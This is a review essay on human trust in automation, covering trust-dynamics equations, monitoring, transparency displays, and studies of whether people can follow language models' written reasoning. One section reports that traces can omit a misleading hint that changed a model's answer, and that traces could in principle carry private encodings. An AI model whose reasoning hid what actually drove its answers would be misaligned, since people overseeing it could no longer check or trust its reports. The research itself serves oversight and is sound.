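| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 8.4 |

The short fault lowers trust by 4.2 points. About three of those points are due to the fault itself and the rest to the lost output, so trust would have dropped even if the operator had kept production up by hand. About three-quarters of the loss comes back on the first good trial, because the term for the previous fault is positive. Recovery is slow after that, with the remaining gap shrinking by 43% per trial. Three trials after the long fault is repaired, trust is still below its old level.

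Someone could produce ratings like these just by remembering roughly how much they trusted the plant last time and noticing how the latest trial went. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding data from two trials back did not improve the fit. Older events still affect trust, because each rating includes 57% of the one before, which includes 57% of the one before that. Trust in this sense summarises past incidents in one number, which would suit a busy person better than a list. The participants were new to the plant, though, and Raeth and Reising assumed that experienced pilots would give older events more weight.

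The equation describes the ratings, but people may have arrived at them by some other means. If output stays at 100%, it predicts that trust will climb to 11.4 on a ten-point scale. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) found that a Bayesian model in which trust levels off with experience predicted people's ratings better than this type of equation. The equation also predicts that trust always returns to the same level after a repair, whereas Lee and See report that trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiment. They suggest this was because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation was working. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes switching between several linear equations, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance.

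### More than a tally

If trust were a fair tally of an automated system's successes and failures, it would depend only on what the system did. Yang and her co-authors tested this with 75 people, who studied 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen. In each trial, they made an initial choice, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was correct, and rated their trust in the aid.

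Failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. But a wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and a right one raised trust more when the person had first chosen the wrong picture. The aid was equally right or wrong in each comparison, so people were judging it partly by whether it had helped or hurt their results, which is easier to notice than its accuracy.

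Trust also depends on whether people can make sense of a fault. Lee and See describe experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large but constant error. An operator who finds that a pump always delivers 10% too little can raise the setting to compensate. In another study, people continued to rely on faulty automation if they had known about the fault beforehand. A count of errors can't explain these results. People must have a more detailed expectation than "usually works", though not necessarily an explicit model, since an operator can correct for a constant error without knowing its cause.

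### Trust and checking

If trust summarises the automation's record, people who trust it more should check it less. Muir and Moray (1996) found this pattern, along with a strong positive correlation between trusting the automation and using it. Later results are less consistent. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people who trusted automation more monitored it less well, but only in the pooled data from two experiments. Bagheri and Jamieson, who had calculated how often people ought to look, found no relationship between trust and monitoring. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites further work in which trust did not predict whether people detected the automation's failures.

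Studies have found opposite relationships between people's general readiness to trust automation, as measured by questionnaires, and how well they monitor it. In Prinzel's study, people with higher scores were worse monitors. But Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh and colleagues in which people with higher scores caught 53.4% of the failures of steadily reliable automation, compared with 18.7% for people with lower scores. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, which would explain the 1993 result but not Prinzel's.

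A weak relationship is easy to miss in a small experiment. A correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant with 30 participants, but only about 0.25 with 60. If everyone has used the same reliable automation for an hour, their ratings may also be too similar to predict much. So a real but modest relationship could appear only when Bailey and Scerbo combined their data.

But people also have good reasons to check a system more or less often than their trust in it would suggest. Trust mainly reflects how likely a failure seems, whereas Moray and Inagaki's rule for when to look also depends on the stakes and the person's other tasks. A reactor operator may trust a controller completely but still check it every minute because a failure would be disastrous. A driver who distrusts the car's speed control may not check it for a while because they have to watch a cyclist. Trust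 ratings would predict checking well only if the stakes and the demands of other tasks stayed about the same.

The measurements also differ in scale. A trust rating usually covers a whole system over a whole session, while an eye tracker records glances at a single gauge from second to second. Someone who trusts an autopilot overall may still watch it closely as it levels off, because it once surprised them at that point.

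Even a clear inverse correlation between trust and checking wouldn't show that trust reduces checking. People who seldom look at the automation see fewer of its failures than people who look often, so their trust can keep growing while it makes mistakes. Experimenters could test whether trust affects checking by changing trust without changing the automation, for example with gossip like Bliss's, and then counting how often people look. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, concluded from two studies that more complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's ability to monitor highly reliable systems. Task complexity and experience could each change how much people check without changing how they answer a question about trust.

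### From one component to the next

A summary is less useful if it mixes the records of different systems. In the pasteurisation experiments, people mostly kept these records separate. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

Keller and Rice found the opposite in 2010. Their participants steered in a simulated flight task while monitoring gauges with the help of more than one automated aid. Some aids were perfectly reliable and others were not. People treated a perfect aid much like an unreliable one when the two appeared together. Keller and Rice called this system-wide trust, as opposed to trust in each component. Similarly, Foroughi and his co-authors found that people watched displays of very different reliability about equally.

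The difference may come from the tasks. The plant operators chose between manual and automatic control of each pump, so they had a reason to remember which one had failed. Keller and Rice's participants had to keep steering while several similar aids reported on similar gauges. To trust each aid separately, they would have had to remember a separate record for each and update the right one after every error, which is harder to do while steering than maintaining a general impression. No experiment has compared the two arrangements, so this explanation is a guess.

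A language model does many different tasks, and its accuracy can vary between them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people carry expectations from one task to the next. In the study, 240 people used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The system's accuracy was fixed for each task. Participants estimated its accuracy as they went along and decided whether to accept its answers.

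People who ended one task with an estimate ten points higher began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and his co-authors say a rational user would instead start afresh. That standard seems too strict. A system that is good at grammar may well be better than average at planning trips, so some carry-over is sensible if users have no other information. Part of the effect may reflect general optimism, because people who were more inclined to trust automation gave higher estimates to begin with.

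Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone expects a system to be right 60% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it succeed six times out of ten. It then gets nine of the next ten cases right. Bayes' rule combines the two records into 15 out of 20, or 75%. A person who moves half as far ends up at 67.5%. A firmer starting belief should move less, so slow updating is a mistake only if people were as unsure at the start as the calculation assumes.

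These estimates predicted what people did, as trust did in the pasteurisation plant. People who thought the AI was more accurate accepted more of its answers. It is less clear whether confidence in their own ability affected their reliance on it. The paper's abstract reports that confidence reduced reliance when beliefs were held constant, but its introduction reports no such effect.

People's opinions of one system can also affect their opinions of unrelated systems. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. In another, by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw an AI system behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, and did so more strongly than people who saw a human do the same. This is an example of the analogical route, with "AI" as the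 category.

### What task load changes

A heavy workload could make people trust automation more, or simply make them use it more because they can't do everything themselves. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured trust and use separately in 17 US Army aviators. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did four tasks at once and could switch on automation for any task. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. When performance on a task fell too low, a prompt suggested switching on the automation for that task. The aviators rated their workload during the trials and their trust after each one.

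Trust ratings did not predict how much the aviators used the automation, whether they switched it on unprompted or followed a prompt. Reliability also had no detectable effect on use, and the kind of task mattered much more.

| Task | Trials in which aviators switched on the automation unprompted (out of 68) |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 |
| Tracking a target | 51 |
| Communications | 25 |
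| Monitoring the system | 24 |

The first two tasks need continual adjustment, so automation probably saves more work there. System monitoring, at the bottom of the table, is the kind of task that the complacency experiments automated for every participant. These aviators could choose whether to automate it, and usually did not.

Participants' workload ratings did predict whether they followed prompts, averaging 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they didn't. The direct test of task load showed no effect, but it was weak because the two difficulty sequences it compared, 3-9-6-9-3 and 9-3-9-6-9, both mixed easy and hard periods and had similar averages (6 and 7.2). The link with rated workload is therefore better evidence that busy people accept help, although dealing with prompts may itself have made participants feel busier.

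The study doesn't report whether workload changed trust. Patton and colleagues cite other evidence that trust rises as tasks get harder. Trust may also affect workload. Ranes and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which people reported a higher workload as their trust in unreliable automation fell, perhaps because they had to check it more.

Using the automation improved the aviators' scores by about one point for every 10% increase in use, but did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and her co-authors think this is because the aviators kept monitoring it. The aviators may instead have turned to the automation when they were busiest, which would hide any relief it gave them.

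Seventeen people are too few to show that trust has no effect on use. In 1994, Lee and Moray found that an equation of the same general kind, which also included operators' confidence in their own manual control, explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how they used automation. Their operators had time to see a controller fail and decide whether they could do better. An aviator with four tasks and five minutes may follow a prompt without changing their opinion of the automation, because they would otherwise have to drop one of the tasks.

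## Displays that show a system's reasoning

Transparency is the display of a system's inputs, reasons, plans or uncertainty to its user. It gives the user some evidence about whether the system is right in the current case, which they can't judge from trust built up over months. Even people who have never studied the mechanism can use the display to judge the system's process, which Lee and See counted among the grounds for trust. But users have to read the display, and people who supervise automation are often busy.

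### One route, three levels

Many designers follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels match the older division of situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and thinking ahead. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) sums up the levels as what the system is trying to do, why, and what should happen.

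Suppose a truck has to deliver medicine by 14:00. It is due to take the coast road, but a route-planning aid proposes the hill road.

| Level | Question | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | Change to the hill road. Goal: arrive by 14:00 |
| 2 | Why? | Coast road: flood at the bridge, 40 minutes' delay. Hill road: clear, normally 15 minutes longer |
| 3 | What does it expect? | Arrival at 13:50 by the hill road or 14:15 by the coast road. Uncertain: fog on the pass |

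With only the first level, the driver could only accept or reject the proposal. Suppose she has heard on the radio that roadworks are adding 20 minutes to the hill road. The second level lists the information used in the calculation, and the list doesn't include the roadworks. She can correct the forecast for the hill road to 14:10 herself, which is still five minutes better than the coast road. The aid missed the roadworks but still picked the faster route, so a mistake in a system's reasoning isn't enough reason to reject its advice.

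### Agreeing more without judging better

A display can make people agree with a system more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied this by asking people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, all of which change with conditions such as rain or traffic.

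An automated aid recommends one vehicle, and the person accepts or rejects the advice. A plain display shows how much weight the aid gives each factor. The most transparent display adds bar graphs of the aid's scores. Symbols on the graphs show each condition the aid included and how much that condition raised or lowered the score. If the aid has overlooked a thunderstorm, the storm appears on the map but not on the graph.

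Signal detection theory provides two measures of how well people use such advice. Let H be the share of right recommendations that a person accepts, and F the share of wrong ones that they accept. Then:

- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Bias, c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A person with a sensitivity of zero accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative c means the person leans towards agreeing.

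In the invented example below, an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| | Plain display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 74 of 80 (92.5%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 14 of 20 (70%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| All recommendations accepted | 74 | 83 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 85 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Bias, c | −0.26 | −0.66 |

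With the transparent display, the person agrees nine more times but is no better at telling right advice from wrong. Because most of the advice is right, agreeing more often still leads to three more correct decisions. If only half the advice were right, the display would reduce correct decisions from about 78 to about 74 at the same rates of acceptance. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make a display look helpful when it has only made people more likely to accept advice.

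Something similar happened in the first of two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). In it, 73 students accepted 92% of correct recommendations with the transparent display and 88% with the plain one. Their bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, but their sensitivity did not detectably change.

Other experiments have found an improvement in sensitivity. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students complete 100 missions with a plain display and 100 with a transparent one, using an aid that was right 75% of the time. Sensitivity was 1.81 with the plain display and 2.15 with the transparent one. With the transparent display, students accepted about 91% of right advice instead of 86%, and rejected 73% of wrong advice instead of 72%. They also leaned more towards agreeing with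 the aid, so they would have accepted more wrong advice if they had not become better at telling it from right advice.

### Gains in speed and accuracy

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. About half were military, and eight used Chen's model. Overall, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, but the results varied with the task, the kind of system and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

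The review limits this conclusion to people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise it with some power to direct it. The conclusion does not cover people who only monitor a system, the closest of the three roles to a pilot watching an autopilot. In a later experiment by the same group, 34 ship navigators interpreted displays from an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Across 16 traffic situations, more transparency improved their situation awareness without increasing their workload. But interpreting the display was their task, so the result may not apply to a navigator who is also handling a ship.

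More information can speed up decisions in the vehicle task. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) compared two fairly detailed displays in a study of 193 people. One showed only the aid's final scores, and the other also showed how the aid had calculated them. Participants had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate and whether to take its advice.

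| | Final scores only | Scores and calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice and judged its information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

People were no better at rejecting wrong advice with the fuller display. Gegoff and her co-authors attribute the gain in speed to the use of symbols and graphs, where many earlier studies had used text. The fuller display also saves people from redoing the sum to check a final score, because they can look for a missing symbol or a wrong number in the calculation on the screen.

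The fuller display also changed how much the aid's record mattered. When people saw only final scores, those whose aid was right 65% of the time made worse use of its correct advice than those whose aid was right 90% of the time. When they could also see the calculation, this difference disappeared. They seem to have judged each recommendation on the evidence displayed and relied less on expectations formed from the aid's earlier failures.

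Expectations may still have affected how people handled wrong advice. With the fuller display, they rejected 76% of it when the aid was often wrong and 65% when it was seldom wrong. This is weaker evidence, because the experiment as a whole found no reliable effect of the aid's record on rejections.

Two summaries of wider sets of experiments are more favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and made people depend more on the automation. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments with the vehicle task, including their own two, and found higher sensitivity, faster decisions, lower workload and more trust. Sensitivity improved because people accepted more correct advice. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, which is usually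 the reason for having a supervisor.

Adding information to a display can also do harm. In the first of Wright's two experiments, participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while looking out for targets, and an aid sometimes suggested a different route. They had information about events on their current route but no information of their own about the alternative. Seeing the aid's reasons made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions. When the display added information whose meaning was unclear, they did worse again and their trust matched the aid's performance less well.

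In the second experiment, the map showed events on both routes. The aid's reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, but the ambiguous information again appeared to encourage complacency, as people performed worse and decided faster. Wright and colleagues use "complacent" mainly for people who accepted wrong suggestions. Some of these people may have checked carefully and misunderstood what they saw, which would not be complacency. The short decision times suggest that at least some people gave up on the extra information.

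### Reading the reasons in a hurry

People in the vehicle experiments usually had plenty of time and nothing else to do. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Transparency improved accuracy even when people were hurried, but it did not reduce the harm of time pressure.

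Twelve seconds is a short time for this task. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, where people had up to 25 seconds, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average, so many probably took longer than 12. Time pressure also differs from divided attention, since a hurried person may still have only one thing to think about. But Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency did not offset the negative effect of adding tasks that had no automation either.

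This makes sense if a transparent display competes for attention like any other instrument. A person has to look at the graph, compare its symbols with those on the map, and remember any mismatch while working out whether it changes the answer. These steps take up glances and working memory that the other tasks also need. This competition probably also explains why people with better attention control gained more from transparency in data that Tatasciore and her co-authors mention. In one experiment, people with poorer attention control did not benefit at all.

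Transparency may not help people when the situation keeps changing. Patton and colleagues gave people an aid for judging whether others had hostile intentions as events unfolded, and found that transparency had no significant effect on any measure of performance. They suggest that it may be less useful in dynamic work, particularly when the mental demands are high. One null result is limited evidence for this, but most experiments supporting transparency have used static tasks where, unlike in a cockpit, the situation doesn't change while the user decides.

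A display might instead direct people's attention to the cases that need it. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the participants saw each recommendation labeled "highly confident" (the aid was 90% sure) or "somewhat confident" (60% sure). The labels were accurate. Participants accepted highly confident advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and decided on it faster (10.3 seconds versus 12.0). Their sensitivity was about the same for both kinds of advice, and overall they did no better than people without labels.

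The labels could have saved people a lot of effort. The table compares people's accuracy with the accuracy they would have had by accepting everything. The percentages for people's own decisions are calculated from the reported acceptance and rejection rates.

| Label | Plain display | Transparent display | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 86% | 90% | 90% |
| Somewhat confident | 81% | 83% | 60% |

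Checking easily justified the effort when the aid was only somewhat confident. When it was highly confident, people took about ten seconds on each decision and did no better than someone who never checked, or slightly worse with the plain display. A busy person could have followed the highly confident advice without checking and used the time for something else, if they could accept missing the one recommendation in ten that was wrong.

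A general instruction to be careful seems to achieve even less. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people whose trust did not match the aid's performance received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The transparent display improved accuracy and speed and reduced workload, but the message neither improved accuracy by itself nor made the display more useful. Like the reminders in the Volvo experiment, it gave people no reason to expect an error in the case in front of them.

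### Choosing how much to see

If reading a display takes effort, people may do best when they can call up details as needed. Tatasciore and her co-authors thought that people who asked for details would also study them more thoroughly. In the two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people used the plain display, the transparent one, and a version that let them choose between the two for each mission. The transparent display appeared immediately, and its designers had kept it uncluttered.

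| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose the transparent display | 39% | 43% |
| People who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| People who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

In the first experiment, people chose the details for missions they had rated as harder. Those missions had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest. People chose the details for 40% of missions when a mistake would reduce their bonus more and 37% when it would reduce it less, which was not a significant difference. Moray and Inagaki's rule for when to look implies that people should also have chosen the details more often when the stakes were higher, but they may not have cared much about the bonus.

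In both experiments, people who could choose whether to see the details were no more accurate than people given either fixed display. The first experiment was a poor test, because the transparent display did not improve sensitivity even when everyone had to use it. The second was closer to the earlier experiments that had found a benefit. People may have misjudged which missions they needed help with, or accepted a few errors to save effort. The researchers couldn't tell whether people did better on the missions for which they chose the details, since those missions were probably harder.

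Another possibility is that people neglect an aid's reasons because the aid also gives them an answer. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students no added information, the aid's final scores, or both the scores and the calculation behind them. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation from the aid and 60 without one.

Students examined the information slightly more closely without a recommendation, correctly judging whether it was accurate on 94% of missions, compared with 93% when the aid also recommended a vehicle. But they chose the right vehicle less often without a recommendation, on 85% of missions compared with 89%. Added information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. That contrast is uncertain, because a direct test found no significant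 difference in the benefit between the two conditions.

The same experiment shows that more information does not always speed people up. Correct decisions took 19.9 seconds with only the final scores and 15.7 with the full calculation, but 14.2 with no added information. Students who had the information also had to judge its accuracy, which accounts for some of the extra time.

### A theory of depletion

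In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose a theory of why explanations sometimes help and sometimes hurt. In their theory, an explanation can lead people to question their own judgement, which takes up working memory and wears down their sense of control over the decision. They propose that people disengage from the system when that sense of control falls low enough. The work consists of equations and simulations, with no human participants.

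In the model, a person's sense of control starts at 1 and grows or shrinks at an average rate of

μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

per ten minutes, where I is the amount of information on a scale from 0 to 5. Random fluctuations in attention push it up or down around this trend. The rate is positive below a level of about 1.53 and negative above it. At level 1, the average sense of control has risen to 1.08 after 20 minutes. At level 4, it has fallen to 0.59. A person who can hold four items in working memory gives up at 0.5, which at level 4 takes about 25 minutes on average. The best policy in the model is to offer information while people feel in control and withhold it once they are running low.

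Margondai and Mouloua ran thousands of simulations, and the results matched their predictions. But the simulations used the same equations as the predictions, so the match is a check on the mathematics and not evidence about how people think. They also chose the constants to reproduce earlier findings that people do best with a moderate amount of explanation. Some of the published figures don't follow from the model. At level 4, the equation for the average gives 0.07 after 100 minutes, but the paper's results table gives 0.45.

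The vehicle experiments don't fit the theory well. More detail lowered people's workload in several of them. In both 2025 experiments on choosing transparency, the fully transparent display helped people accept correct advice only in the last block of missions and made no difference in the first. If explanations steadily drained people, the benefit should have shrunk over time. But these experiments don't refute the theory, because people had breaks and were still learning the task, and nobody measured their sense of control. Margondai and Mouloua say an experiment to test their predictions is under way.

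### Knowing the system or checking its answer

A transparent display may help users by giving them an explicit model of the system, or only by giving them better information for checking its latest answer. Users can do the vehicle task entirely by checking. If the map shows three relevant conditions and the graph shows two, the aid has missed one. A user can find the gap by comparing symbols, without knowing why the aid missed that condition or when it will do so again.

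People were good at this kind of comparison. The students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* were right 93% and 94% of the time. Roughly a third of the missions contained inaccurate information, so always answering "accurate" would have been right only about two-thirds of the time. To decide what to do about an error, the students also had to work out whether it changed which vehicle was better, as the truck driver did with the roadworks. Working this out requires a model of the task but not of the aid.

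In Wright's first experiment, too, the aid's reasons may have helped because they gave people some information about the alternative route, which was missing from their map. In the second experiment, the map covered both routes, and the reasons made little difference to complacency. If people had been learning how the aid worked, that knowledge should still have been useful.

To find out whether users learn a model of the system, an experimenter could let them work with the transparent display for an hour, remove it, and ask them which new missions the aid would get wrong. None of these experiments did this, and the answer might have been uninformative anyway. The researchers describe two kinds of error, missing a condition and miscalculating its effect, but give no rule for when either would occur, so there may have been nothing for users to learn. Patton and colleagues did withdraw their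 aid abruptly and found little sign that people had learned to do the task themselves, but this tested their knowledge of the task rather than of the aid.

Giving users better information for checking an answer is still useful, as long as the display shows the calculation that produced the answer. The graphs in the vehicle task did, but users can't assume the same of a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes before its answer. Checking also takes attention every time, since a user with only the graph has to read it on every mission. Someone who knew that an aid always ignored thunderstorms could limit their checks to stormy days.

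## Reading the written reasoning of language models

The reasoning trace that a language model writes before its answer often reads like someone thinking aloud, with plans, doubts and corrections. Many AI products show users the trace or a summary of it.

Users may read a model's reasoning trace to find out how it reached its answer, or to check whether the answer is right. A trace can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. For example, a sound argument can help users check an answer even if the model reached that answer some other way. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between how faithful a trace was and whether the answer was correct.

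### How a trace can help without being a record

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it runs a limited calculation on all the text so far, adds the result to the text and starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

S(k) is the text after k steps, M(S(k)) is the token the model produces from it, and ⊕ appends that token to the text. Only the text carries information from one step to the next. Software may store intermediate results to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text.

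One analogy compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would write down what they needed to continue, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave out most of the working.

Another example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get 42, it computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. If it writes down only the sequence, none of these multiplications appear. It could also write down every second number and recompute the others when it needs them. Or it could add ten to each number before writing it, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract the ten before each use. All of these methods reach 42, but a reader would struggle to work out any of them from what the program wrote.

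The example shows that private codes are possible, but doesn't establish that language models use them. The same account gives a reason to take traces seriously. If a calculation is too long for one step, the model has to pass information on through the text, so the trace must contain at least part of what the answer depends on.

A language model's written reasoning, or trace, can omit something that decided its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which researchers add a misleading hint to a question. The model changes its answer to match, but its trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. Someone reading the trace would see an ordinary solution. They would have to remove the hint and run the model again to discover that it mattered.

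A trace can also describe work that the model really did, but on something other than what it was asked about. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces that led to wrong answers on counting tasks. In the largest group, the model wrote out its own copy of the sequence and reported where the copy ended, which may not be where the original ended. Some companies hide the trace and show users only a paraphrase.

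### Guessing which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how the sentences in a trace depend on one another. They had two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 easy maths word problems, which produced 30 traces. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they followed four steps:

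1. Take the problem and the trace up to just before the later sentence, called the target.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and leave everything else in place.
3. Have the model write the next sentence again, with randomness turned off so that only the deletion could change the result.
4. Have another language model rate how similar the new sentence is to the original, from 0 to 10.

A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a rating of 8 or more meant that it had not. The researchers left out cases in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

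They then showed 80 people with university degrees 50 questions based on these results. Each question marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target sentence. Participants saw how the changed target would begin and had to choose the sentence whose removal would cause that change. The best scorers earned a bonus.

On average, people chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People who took longer over a question did no better on it, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a detectable difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants agreed on an answer. These majority answers were right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to the main text, which would be 10 of the 25.

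One problem shows why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have looked for something else first. Many readers would presumably choose the earlier sentence that restated the length of a sprint, but deleting that sentence made little difference, probably because the original problem also gave the length.

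This example also shows a weakness in the method. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that deleting a step may change nothing if the model has another route to the same result, even if it used that step. Levy and his co-authors deleted only one sentence at a time, so they would have missed a sentence's influence whenever another sentence could have the same effect. A reader could therefore correctly identify where the model got a fact and still mispredict which deletion would change the next sentence.

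The low scores are still informative because the instructions said that the question was about deletion. People with an explicit model of a system should be able to predict how it will respond to a change, and these readers could not. But nobody knows how well they would have done with text written by a person. They might also have been unable to predict what a student who wrote "hmm" before a calculation would have written without it.

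People also scored higher on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%, which is worse than guessing). This suggests that Qwen3's traces misled them, though with only 50 questions, the choice of questions could account for some of the gap. The study used easy problems that both models always solved, and it tested links between sentences rather than between the trace and the final answer. It therefore doesn't show whether a reader could have used these traces to catch a mistake.

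### Reasoning that persuades

A trace that sets out steps the reader can test, as the graphs in the vehicle-choice experiments did, can help the reader check an answer even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached that answer. But readers may accept the answer because the text looks thorough.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an experiment that tested this. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers, studying ten past decisions and then judging 40 candidates, earning $0.075 for each correct judgement. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, the strongest of the three predictors, and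 the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

Participants always made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, then made a final decision. Some saw no reasoning, some saw brief reasoning, and some saw extensive reasoning that reached the recommendation in three different ways.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, no fit rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
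| Agreed with the AI, fit rating visible to the person only | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the fit rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Chen and his co-authors found that people who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more often and gained less from information that only they had. The researchers describe agreement as trust, though it is closer to reliance. The length of the reasoning made little difference to how often people agreed.

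The loss was two or three points out of 18, so people still used most of their extra knowledge. Part of the loss may be an artefact, because displayed reasoning slightly improved accuracy when people had no extra information, according to the paper, and a higher starting point leaves less to gain. But the extra agreement in the second half is harder to defend, because participants knew that the AI was missing an important fact. They could not have found that gap by checking the AI's steps, since its reasoning could be sound for the two ratings it had.

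*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, May 2026) reports a preregistered study in which 559 people each answered ten logic questions of the kind used in the US law-school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI chatbot at least once per question. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

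| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Correct according to the participant | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summary raised trust without improving people's answers. The full trace also raised trust, and the people who saw it did worse. But the full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The researchers chose questions on which both models scored five out of ten, but the smaller model may still have given worse help when participants asked follow-up questions. The comparison between summaries and answers alone avoids this problem because both groups used GPT-5.

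People's accounts of how they used the chatbot suggest that relying on it also contributed to the lower scores. In the full-trace group, 35% used it as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. Anyone who always copied the model would score five, and the full-trace group scored closer to that than the other groups did. Fewer people in the full-trace group worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's (21%, versus 29% in the summary group). About one in ten people with the full trace found it a burden. One described the responses as "so incredibly long", and another asked the model to "dumb it down".

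### Right and wrong exam answers

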